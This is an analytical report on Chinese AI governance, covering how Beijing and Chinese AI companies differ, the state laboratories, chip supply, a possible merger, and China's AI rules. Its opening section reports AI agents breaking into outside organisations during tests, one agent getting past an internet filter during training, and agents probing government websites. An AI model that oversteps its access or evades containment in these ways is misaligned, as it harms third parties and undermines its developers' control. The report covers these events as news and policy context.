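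Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are less exposed because their advertising, shopping or cloud businesses would survive a year without a better model, as would Alibaba's and Tencent's.

### Why did OpenAI and Anthropic pause training in 2026?

Both companies stopped some of their work, despite commercial pressure, after their own models broke into other organisations' computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its largest planned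 run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI began a wider pause within a month. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) quotes the company's decision to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By November its GPT-6.2 Astra was in the top two on Epoch AI's index, so the company was still at the frontier after the pause.

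Anthropic's pause was narrower. In July the company disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. Six months earlier, it had weakened a promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

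In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to pace frontier development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Both companies had just paused on their own and found it awkward to do so alone. The pauses lasted weeks and each company chose the scope of its own, so they are weak evidence that either would accept a long halt.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). He pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model, which suggests that he wants each company to decide when to wait. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it has less need than Anthropic to sell access to the best model. But it has been trying to catch up, and a general slowdown could keep it behind.

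### The three parties compared

Beijing is publicly cautious about competition in AI. In early 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" in the field. The government has nevertheless let companies keep training larger models. The row on fears in the table below is partly an inference from what each party tries to prevent.

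| | Chinese government | Chinese AI companies | American AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | AI throughout the economy; "exploring" pathways to AGI | AGI at most leading developers; superintelligence at Alibaba | AGI; an automated AI researcher by March 2028 at OpenAI |
| Source of income | Taxes, which grow if AI makes the economy more productive | API fees, cloud services and investors' money; advertising, shopping or games at the large groups | Subscriptions, API fees and investors' money; advertising, shopping or cloud services at the large groups |
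| Openness | Allows open weights, but has proposed export licences for the most advanced models | Mostly open weights, with private training data and code | Mostly closed, with some smaller open models |
| Harm most feared | Social instability, dependence on foreign technology and the loss of Chinese technology abroad | Too few chips, too little money and the loss of users to rivals | Loss of the technical lead; at OpenAI and Anthropic, also agents that escape control |
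| Attitude to a slowdown | Opposes "unrestrained" competition, but has not stopped companies from training larger models | Z.ai promises to keep scaling; Liang seems in no hurry | OpenAI and Anthropic favour pacing; Meta sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown |

Liang may be patient partly because he is behind. ChinaTalk observes that a follower has an interest in the race being far from over. The table doesn't show differences within each column. For example, Meta and DeepSeek have argued for open models, while OpenAI and Alibaba keep their best ones closed.

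### Where do Chinese companies and Beijing disagree?

The clearest conflict is over foreign markets. Chinese companies win users abroad by publishing their models' weights, but this also gives part of their technology to anyone who wants it. Beijing's draft export rules would limit publication for the most advanced models. But ChinaTalk notes that the rules exempt technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final.

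Companies also lose business abroad if customers see them as arms of the Chinese state. In October the American government ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, citing data security and supply-chain risks. In ChinaTalk's reading, Liang does not want DeepSeek to be "an out-and-proud part of China, Inc." but accepts that working more closely with Chinese suppliers is inevitable.

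Chips are the second source of friction, because Beijing wants companies to buy Chinese ones, while developers want whichever chips train their next model fastest. According to ChinaTalk's account of the leaked minutes, Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to the larger internet companies. Liang said those companies needed them more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", presumably foreign ones that American export rules keep out of China. He was buying from Huawei mainly to support the domestic industry. His investors were less sure about Chinese chips, and asked more questions about training on them than about any other subject.

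The conflict is smaller for companies that mainly need to run finished models. Z.ai serves customers from a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips. It had to write its own software to get around their limited memory, and says that for coding they now offer about the same value for money as imported chips. It makes no such claim about training frontier models, which is harder. Alibaba benefits from the policy because it designs its own chips, and it supplied about 72% of the chips in a data centre that the state-owned operator China Unicom was building in Qinghai. But it also announced a partnership with Nvidia on the day of Wu's speech.

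Content rules slow companies down. Baidu, for example, had to wait for approval to release ERNIE. The rules mostly affect companies with large consumer services, such as ByteDance and Baidu. Z.ai now earns most of its money from coding, where customers rarely ask about politics. Content rules therefore give Beijing less influence over coding, which is the fastest-growing part of the industry and which Liang and Z.ai both see as the route to more capable AI.

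Relocation affects fewer companies, but it sets their interests against Beijing's more directly. A founder who moves to Singapore may gain easier access to foreign investors, chips and buyers. Beijing loses the company's taxes and some control over it, and the company's technology may end up with an American owner, as Manus's nearly did. DeepSeek would have less to gain from leaving, because it has raised its money at home.

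### Where do they agree?

AI companies and Beijing both want organizations to use a lot of AI. Companies that charge by the token earn more when hospitals, factories and government offices adopt their models, and Beijing's AI Plus initiative promotes the same adoption. Z.ai plans to move from coding into procurement, finance and customer service, and is running pilots in law and education. Beijing doesn't have to force such a company to spread the use of AI, because the company would do so for the money.

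They also agree that China should not depend on American chips forever. Liang spoke of a "historic mission" when he discussed the shortage, and Z.ai wants to control its own costs. They disagree with Beijing about how much performance to give up in the meantime.

Chinese AI companies and Beijing have had little to disagree about on AGI so far, because the models that Liang hopes will help to build AGI are the same ones that Beijing wants in factories and offices. They would come into conflict if the companies put their scarce chips into self-improving research systems at the expense of services that industry could use, or if the government decided that such systems were dangerous. DeepSeek would be the most likely to resist, since Liang has said that the first purpose of its models is to help DeepSeek build better ones.

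## Could the Chinese state build advanced AI without the private companies?

The Chinese state could probably train a large model by itself, but it has not shown that it can match Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot. Its most capable laboratory builds on weights that Alibaba gives away. The state's main advantage is that it could gather more chips for one project than any Chinese company is known to have used. It would still need the companies' engineers to train a frontier model on them.

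### How good are the state laboratories' models?

State and private research overlap in China. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes laboratories that a local government sets up with a university and a company, such as Zhejiang Lab, which has Alibaba as a partner. Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, calculated that companies such as iFlytek, Huawei and ZTE managed nearly 40% of the government's 469 known State Key Laboratories in 2022. Four other laboratories depend mainly on public money and are the most likely core of a state project.

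Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up in 2018, matters more for the computing power it supplies than for the models it develops. According to MERICS's *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, its "Cloud Brain" cluster has helped Huawei and Baidu train language models. The laboratory built its best-known model, PanGu-α, with Huawei in 2021, and private companies' models have long since surpassed it.

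The Beijing Academy of AI once led the field in model size. Its Wu Dao 2.0, released in June 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Since then, the academy has worked mostly on smaller models for search, images and robots. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the Wu Dao project, also helped found the company now called Z.ai, whose general models are much stronger than the academy's.

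The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation makes Zidong Taichu, a model that handles images and sound as well as text. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports a claimed 100 billion parameters for version 3.0. Unlike Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, Zidong Taichu is not near the top of the general rankings.

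Shanghai AI Laboratory has come closest to the private companies. In February 2026 it released Intern-S1-Pro, a model for scientific work with a trillion parameters, of which it uses about 22 billion at a time, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports the laboratory's own tests, in which the model scored slightly below Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on general knowledge (86.6 against 87.1) and well below it on programming (74.3 against 85.0). It beat Kimi K2.5 on eight of nine science tests, often by a wide margin.

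Intern-S1-Pro scored 52.5 on a set of biology tasks, compared with 10.7 for Kimi K2.5, but the laboratory had trained Intern-S1-Pro on data from the same collection as the tasks. The result shows that the laboratory can specialise a model well, which is easier than building a strong general one.

The laboratory also built on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which *Intern-S1* (2025) reports was the language component of the laboratory's previous model, Intern-S1. The laboratory then expanded Intern-S1 into Intern-S1-Pro and trained it on another 6 trillion tokens of text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so this additional training took about 8×10²³ FLOP, not counting reinforcement learning. That is about one-seventh of the estimate for Kimi K2.5.

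The laboratory's next-generation 35-billion-parameter model also started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, according to its download page, InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a paper published in August, describes a 397-billion-parameter version. That version probably started from Alibaba's largest open Qwen3.5 model, because the two are the same size.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's recent work doesn't show that it could replace Alibaba. The laboratory trained smaller models from scratch in 2023 and 2024, and using free model weights makes sense for a laboratory that wants to work on chemistry and biology. But if Alibaba stopped publishing its models, the laboratory would have to find another base model or train its own. A MERICS profile from around the end of 2024 described state-backed laboratories as front-runners in Chinese AI, but the private models released since then have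 made that judgement out of date.

### Is Wuhan an alternative route to AGI?

Hannas and colleagues argue that Western observers pay too much attention to language models and have overlooked a state programme in Wuhan. It began in May 2021, when the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI". A second group, led by Peking University, arrived in November 2022 to build a "large-scale social simulator".

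The programme is based on embodiment, in which an AI system learns by acting in a real or simulated environment and observing what happens, rather than from a fixed collection of text as a language model does. Zhu Songchun, the former University of California professor behind the approach, sums it up as "small data, big tasks". Developers also give the system values in advance, which are meant to motivate it to explore and to keep its behaviour in line with the Party's priorities.

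The two parts of the programme are meant to supply the environment. Companies in Wuhan use the AI in their work, which gives it practical problems to learn from. The simulator models a society of millions of people, and officials could use it to test policies or monitor crowd movements. Zhu presented version 1.0 in October 2024, and China's main science foundation included related work in its AGI research guide in January 2025.

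If this worked, it could matter more than another Chinese chatbot, because China might need fewer of the chips it has trouble buying. Hannas and colleagues say it could be far more important than DeepSeek, but their evidence comes largely from official plans and the developers' own statements. A simulator could help a city government manage traffic or watch its residents without bringing AGI any closer. No system trained this way has publicly matched a leading language model across a wide range of tasks.

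The computing power behind it is also modest. The Wuhan AI Computing Center had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024 (one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). That is about as much as 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, if the figure is for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Wuhan as a whole expected to reach 30 exaflops (30,000 petaflops) in 2025, but this capacity would be spread over several separate networks and shared with many other users.

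### What does state money buy?

Most of the public money for AI strengthens private companies. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, which invested in DeepSeek, started with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), less than a sixth of what Alibaba plans to spend over three years. Provinces that want a share usually have to contribute their own money.

Basic research gets more money, but that money is spread across all the sciences, including AI. Luong reports 2023 budgets of 170 billion yuan for the Chinese Academy of Sciences and 42.8 billion for the National Natural Science Foundation. That December, the foundation announced plans to fund six basic research projects on generative AI.

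Many cities issue computing vouchers, which typically cover 30% to 60% of a company's spending on renting chips for training. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered as much as $1.1 million. A voucher can keep a start-up in business, but it doesn't add to the country's stock of chips. If Hangzhou outbids Shanghai for a company, it may just train the same model in a different data centre.

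Shanghai has also built a district for AI start-ups. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission says the district has attracted more than 150 companies working on large models, and investment funds on the order of 100 billion yuan. The city gains jobs and taxes from these companies, but hosting them doesn't give it a laboratory that could do their work if they left.

Local governments waste some of this money by copying one another, since officials win promotion for visible results in fields that Beijing favours. Luong quotes a market research firm which found that many regions had set up AI funds despite having few local AI companies. A typical government fund puts in 20% to 30% of its target and seeks the rest from private investors, but the money often comes from state-owned companies and banks, so the state carries more of the risk than it appears to.

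In July 2025, Xi Jinping complained about provinces pursuing the same industries. After naming AI, computing power and electric vehicles, he asked, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" Some provinces have specialised. American Affairs gives the example of Guizhou, a poor province with cheap hydroelectric power, which has concentrated on data centres and has no leading model developers.

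### How many chips could the state gather?

The state most lacks advanced chips, which money can't easily buy. MERICS (2025) found that China had ample funding and a large pool of talent but limited access to these chips. Since October 2022, Washington has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. It later also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, which keeps an AI chip supplied with data. Because of the restrictions on machines, SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, has to use older equipment that takes more steps and produces more faulty chips.

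Estimates of China's AI chip output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. A 910C's rated speed is about four-fifths of an H100's, so the planned chips would match about 480,000 H100s. A memory shortage may have kept actual output well below that.

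Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods* describes a system of more than 8,000 Ascend chips due at the end of 2026, and a system of 15,488 chips due a year later, with 30 exaflops of computing power in 8-bit arithmetic. The later system would deliver about 1.9 petaflops per chip, roughly the same as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, at that precision.

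Guizhou gives a rough idea of how much computing power the state could pool. American Affairs projects that the province will have 190 exaflops in 2026, spread over more than fifty data centres, and equates this with 47,000 H100s. That conversion assumes about 4 petaflops per H100, Nvidia's highest rating for the chip. At the 1 petaflop that an H100 delivers in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, 190 exaflops would equal 190,000 chips. The correct figure depends on how Guizhou measures its exaflops.

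The table below shows how much training each pool of chips could do in three months at 40% of its theoretical speed, a typical rate for a well-run cluster. The 2024 row is based on ChinaTalk's estimate that China added a million AI chips that year, and on the assumption that they averaged a fifth of an H100's speed.

| Chips in the pool | Equivalent in H100s | Three-month training run |
|---|---|---|
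| All of Guizhou, lower count | 47,000 | 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP |
| All of Guizhou, higher count | 190,000 | 6×10²⁶ FLOP |
| Chips added nationwide in 2024 | 200,000 | 6×10²⁶ FLOP |
| Huawei's planned 910C output for 2026 | 480,000 | 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP |

The smallest of these runs would be about seven times as large as the largest known Chinese run. Those in the two middle rows would be slightly larger than the estimate for Grok 4. A state project with first claim on the country's chips could therefore match the scale of a 2025 American run.

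In practice the government would get less. Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so fifty data centres are much harder to use than one. Nvidia and Huawei chips also need different software. And the chips are already in use, so the government would have to shut down or slow the chatbots, hospital systems and factory software that it has been urging people to adopt. It could avoid most of these problems by reserving new Huawei chips for a single site, but it would then have to wait for them.

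Huawei is more optimistic. At a sales event for Huawei's business customers in August 2025, board member Tao Jingwen claimed that companies led by Huawei should already be able to largely overcome American limits on computing, Geopolitechs reported. A better test will come in 2027, when DeepSeek plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main training chip for its V5 model, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged Ascend* (2026). The same page has a headline about Nvidia's lead in China shrinking by 80%, but market share is a poor measure of performance when officials press companies to buy Chinese chips.

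The state is also supporting research into chips that compute with light. A new laboratory in Shanghai works on them, but its director says fundamental scientific problems remain, as Jiang reports in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*. These chips are unlikely to help a project that starts in the next few years.

### Does the state have the engineers?

A state project wouldn't need a huge staff. DeepSeek has a small fraction of Anthropic's staff, and Peng Cheng Laboratory alone has around 410 scientists in fields that China considers frontier or strategic. It would be harder to find people who know how to keep a training run stable for weeks and which data will improve the result, because most of the people in China who have done this at the largest scale work for companies.

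The state has recruited prominent scientists from abroad. Zhu left California to lead the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Zhou Bowen, who once worked for IBM, runs Shanghai AI Laboratory. But few of their colleagues in the United States have followed. In her December 2026 article for ChinaTalk, Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. The figure appears to come from the Carnegie Endowment, which tracked researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

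The study measures whether established researchers return. It doesn't assess the younger ones who never left, and DeepSeek's success suggests that China can train excellent researchers at home. Still, Qian says that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, so many of the people a state project would want already work for its rivals.

Pay is one reason Chinese researchers stay in the United States. Qian estimates that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. She doesn't separate state laboratories from companies, so her figure doesn't show whether the state pays less than companies such as Alibaba. Researchers in China also have fewer chips for trying out their own ideas. A state project with a very large cluster could give its own staff more chips for this, which might attract people whom a higher salary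 alone would not.

### What is the "new national system"?

Beijing runs large technical projects through the "new national system" (新型举国体制), in which state bodies, elite laboratories and companies work on a goal set by the government. The older "whole-nation system" (举国体制) relied on state institutes that took orders and did not need to make a profit. The new version keeps the central direction but adds companies and markets.

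In AI, the state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into large-scale products, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Peng Cheng Laboratory is an early example. MERICS says the lab brings partners together and pools scarce chips to train models, but warns that poor coordination could lead to fragmentation and wasted investment. Private companies are therefore part of the system's design, and a project without them would be closer to the old system.

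Chinese officials often cite the "two bombs, one satellite" (两弹一星) programme as proof that a national effort can succeed. Although China was very poor and the Soviet Union had withdrawn its advisers in 1960, it tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970. A committee under Premier Zhou Enlai could order ministries, factories and the army to give the programme whatever it needed.

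The semiconductor funds have a weaker record. Since 2014 the national fund has raised nearly 700 billion yuan in three rounds. Chinese companies now make good memory chips, and in 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. But SMIC remains years behind Taiwan's TSMC. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained several of the people who ran the fund. Local governments also made mistakes. In Wuhan, a district government backed a chip factory project with a planned cost of 128 billion yuan, which failed before making any chips to sell.

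| | Bombs and satellite | Semiconductor funds | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Devices that other countries had already built | Chips as good as the world's best, which keep improving | A system that nobody has built, with no agreed test |
| Where the expertise was | State institutes and the army | Companies, many of them foreign | Mostly private companies in the United States and China |
| Foreign supplies | Soviet help until 1960, little afterwards | Machines, software and materials from several countries | Advanced chips, or the machines to make them |
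| Need to sell the product | None | Strong | Strong for companies, weak for a state project |

Building AGI is more like building a chip industry than building a nuclear bomb. A working bomb remains a deterrent even if a rival builds a better one, but a language model can look outdated within a year. The bomb's designers could also concentrate on one known goal, while AI researchers still disagree about the method. An AGI project would depend directly on the semiconductor funds, because it would run on chips they helped produce.

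A state-run effort would have a better chance if an American company built AGI first. Beijing would then know that AGI was possible, and probably something about how to build it. It could copy a finished system whatever the expense, as it did with the bomb. But it would already be behind, and it would still need enough chips.

### What would happen if Beijing merged the laboratories?

The best-known account of a merger of Chinese AI companies is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, China nationalises AI research in mid-2026 and gathers its best researchers and much of its computing power around one company. In December 2026 the real companies were still separate. The scenario helps readers think through what might happen, but it is not evidence of what Beijing plans. American Affairs, which analyses actual policy, finds that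 the central government is supporting several approaches to AI and has not yet settled on one.

A merger would first pool the companies' chips, including those in Z.ai's cluster, DeepSeek's allocation from Huawei and the large data centres of Alibaba and ByteDance. The merged laboratory could also avoid duplicating experiments. This might free up a lot of computing, since final training runs made up less than half of research computing at both Z.ai and MiniMax.

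The state could also pool companies' data. Qian notes that platforms such as WeChat are closed to outside crawlers and that Chinese companies have little reason to share data with each other. The government could order them to, but this would help less than it once did, because developers now get more of their progress from post-training, in which a model practises specialised tasks. Chat messages are of little use for that. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of computing at OpenAI and Anthropic would rise from 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026.

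Nationalising the private laboratories would probably hurt them most by alienating their researchers. Liang Wenfeng has invested his own money in DeepSeek, and many of his researchers joined to work for him. Some would leave for other Chinese industries or for the United States. The state could take away their passports, but that wouldn't make them share their best ideas with a new manager. A nationalised laboratory would also lose many of the foreign customers who now help pay for its research.

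China would also lose the benefits of competition. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have each produced one of the country's leading models since January 2025, and a single laboratory would have had to choose between their methods before anyone knew which would work. A large organisation with strong official support can still fall behind, as Huawei did with its model PanguLM. Huawei had its own chips and was one of the first Chinese companies to build a large language model. DIGITIMES reports that Huawei executive Richard Yu called the lag unacceptable and took over in 2025. The company relaunched the line in 2026 with a 505-billion-parameter model.

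A merger would also take time. Teams would have to agree on a design, move their software to the same chips and settle who was in charge. At the frontier's recent pace, a six-month interruption would put China around 7 points further behind on Epoch AI's index, nearly doubling its present lag. To go ahead, Beijing would have to believe that the extra chips could make up for the delay.

Beijing could get most of the computing power without merging the companies. It could reserve Huawei's new chips for one or two of them, pay for a cluster and leave the existing managers in charge. Companies that lost their chip supply would object, but the researchers could stay where they were. This would fit the new national system better than nationalisation would, and the state would still rely on private companies to build the model.

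## What legal and informal powers does Beijing have over AI companies?

Beijing's AI rules mostly apply when a company offers a model to the Chinese public. They give regulators strong control over release and use, but the main licensing system exempts internal research, so it largely doesn't cover training. To stop a training run today, officials would have to rely on control of chips, general business law or pressure on the people in charge.

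### Funding and chips

Officials can influence a company before it trains anything. State funds choose which developers to invest in, and cities choose who gets computing vouchers. A Chinese company that wants to list in Hong Kong, as Z.ai and MiniMax did, must first file its plans with the securities regulator, which can hold up the listing. The NDRC can use investment review to block a foreign takeover, as it did with Manus. These powers have less effect on a company with its own money, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek.

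Chips are a stronger means of control because every developer needs them. Beijing can limit imports, as it did with Nvidia's H200, and it can press Huawei on who gets Ascend chips. It has used this influence to help Chinese chip makers, not to limit the size of models. A company cut off from both imports and Huawei could still train on the chips it already had.

### Algorithm registration

The oldest AI-specific power is a register that the CAC introduced in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos, news or products a user sees. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that companies must explain to the government how their apps work and keep officials informed as the technology changes. Regulators look most closely at the apps they think have the most influence on public opinion.

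Registration applies when a product is released and used. It gives officials a description of that product, but not of the model a company plans to build next. Singer and Sheehan consider some of the accompanying duties too vague to enforce, such as "actively transmit positive energy". In their account, the register mattered more because it helped CAC staff learn which information was useful and which changes companies could actually make, and because they later adapted it for generative AI.

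### Do the generative AI measures cover research?

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services that provide AI-generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there.

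The CAC's first draft, from April 2023, was much stricter. It required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, a standard that Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible to meet. According to The Star, the draft would have set Chinese developers back by months, because their early models depended on material from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, some of which China censors. Scholars published suggestions for softening the rules, and Baidu and other companies lobbied for similar changes. The final version required a model's output to comply with China's information controls only if the public could see it.

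Under these measures, a company can therefore train a model of any size, test it and let its own engineers use it without asking the CAC. DeepSeek's next model, which Liang says is meant first to help the company's own researchers, could be exempt during its most important months. If AI systems came to do most AI research, the most important models might be ones the public never used. The measures also don't cover a service offered only to foreigners or a model that a factory runs for its own staff.

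It is less clear whether the approval requirement covers releasing a model's weights. The national safety standard defines a service provider as one that works through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc.", which clearly covers a chatbot or an API but may not cover a file on a download site. Most developers that publish weights also run a public chatbot in China, so they need approval anyway.

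An AI service offered to the public that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. In practice this works as a licence, and Baidu needed approval before it could release ERNIE to the public. Losing that approval would hurt ByteDance, which runs China's most popular chatbot, far more than a lab with foreign customers and investors willing to wait for returns.

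### What do the safety tests measure?

CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) translates into English the test standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, so companies are not legally required to follow it. But one of its stated purposes is to support the registration of public services, so a company that ignored it could expect trouble registering.

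| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

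A chatbot that refused 95% of all test prompts would fail, though press reports sometimes summarize the last two rows as requiring this. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer can't pass by blocking every question about China.

The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern political and other banned content, from inciting subversion to spreading pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None of the 31 concerns how capable a model is or whether it might act against its operators' wishes, though China's separate AI safety frameworks do discuss the latter risk. A far more capable model could pass as easily as a weak one, perhaps more easily, because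 it would better recognise which questions to refuse. To use these tests to slow progress towards AGI, regulators would have to rewrite them.

The standard affects training indirectly. A company must sample each data source before collecting from it, and exclude the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It must sample the data again after collection, record where the data came from, and check the model for backdoors, which are hidden ways to trigger unwanted behaviour. A companion standard covers training data in more detail, and the draft that CSET translated as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* includes political censorship. A developer that wants to release a model in China has to plan for these requirements from the start, but they don't limit how much compute it may use.

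Regulators may also enforce the standard less strictly than its text suggests. CSET doubts that they can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and replacing their models quickly. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and Baidu helped draft the standard, and they had little reason to set pass marks they couldn't meet.

Even so, companies take the rules seriously. Z.ai told investors in its listing document that it had to comply with at least six AI regulations and couldn't be sure officials would always find it compliant. It warned that failure "may expose us to significant legal, financial and operational consequences".

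Regulators can also slow a product without writing a new rule. After a Xiaomi car in assisted-driving mode crashed in March 2025, killing three students, regulators slowed approvals for automated driving. Carmakers had already begun preparing to mass-produce automated vehicles.

### Rules on human-like AI and agents

Five agencies led by the CAC issued rules on human-like AI in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of speaking to provide lasting emotional interaction, such as a virtual girlfriend. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main duties:

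- Providers must assess the safety of a service and report to the provincial cyberspace office before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.
- App stores must check that a provider has done this before they list its app.
- Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors.
- Providers need separate consent before they train models on sensitive personal information from users' conversations, unless another law allows it.

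The fines are capped at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation harms people's life or health, because Chinese ministries can set only small fines in their own rules. Larger fines need a law or a State Council regulation. The serious penalty is an order to stop providing the service. Regulators can also use other laws, such as the personal information law, which allows fines of up to 5% of annual turnover and orders to suspend business.

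ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew features before the rules took effect. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao announced it would close its customised agents from 15 July, citing "product function adjustments". Alibaba's Qwen closed its human-like and user-created agents on 10 July and its broader agent functions on 15 July. The rules exempt workplace assistants and tools that answer factual questions, so Alibaba may have removed more than it had to. Local media cited in *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (The Straits Times) reported that Tencent's Yuanbao issued a similar notice.

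The episode shows how quickly large companies obey when a rule concerns a consumer product, but the two companies gave up little. Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app, so ByteDance stayed in the business. Neither company had to change how it trained its models, and the rules expressly exclude scientific research.

The policy on AI agents, issued on 8 May 2026 by the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT, is milder. Like AI Plus, it takes the form of "opinions", which do not by themselves create licences or fines. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents it as part of AI Plus, meant to make agents both more orderly and more common. In a Q&A translated by Sinocism, a CAC official gave phone assistants and cloud-based agents as examples of products it covers.

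Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) describes the framework as highly significant because regulators had previously treated agents as just another use of language models. The framework may well lead to binding rules, as algorithm registration did for generative AI. For now, it mainly directs companies towards uses the government favours.

### Do any AI rules apply before release?

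Chinese regulators generally act only when an AI product reaches the public, but ethics review also applies to research. MIIT and nine other agencies introduced trial measures in spring 2026, and Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities* lists scientific research among the activities they cover. An organisation whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up an ethics committee to review it.

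High-risk work also needs a review by outside experts. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) lists developing systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, mental state or health. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* adds systems that can mobilise public opinion and systems capable of highly autonomous decision-making. A frontier model trained as an agent could plausibly fall into either of the last two categories.

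An August 2025 draft on AI ethics provided for follow-up reviews at least every 12 months, or every six months for work that needed outside experts, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* (2026). In an emergency, reviewers would normally have had 72 hours to decide. The final version may differ.

On paper, reviewers could stop a dangerous project before training began. But the company's own committee does the first review, and its members are unlikely to block a project that the founder cares about. Companies must also submit proof of the review when they register an algorithm, but they register when a product is about to reach users, so a company that never registered a model would have less reason to fear the check. The measures are new, so there is little evidence of how strictly officials will apply them to frontier research.

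### Where does the general AI law stand?

China has no general AI law. The State Council listed a draft as a preparatory item in its 2023 and 2024 plans, but in 2025 replaced it with a vaguer promise to advance legislation for AI's healthy development, as the legal scholar Zhang Linghan noted in an article quoted by Geopolitechs (2025).

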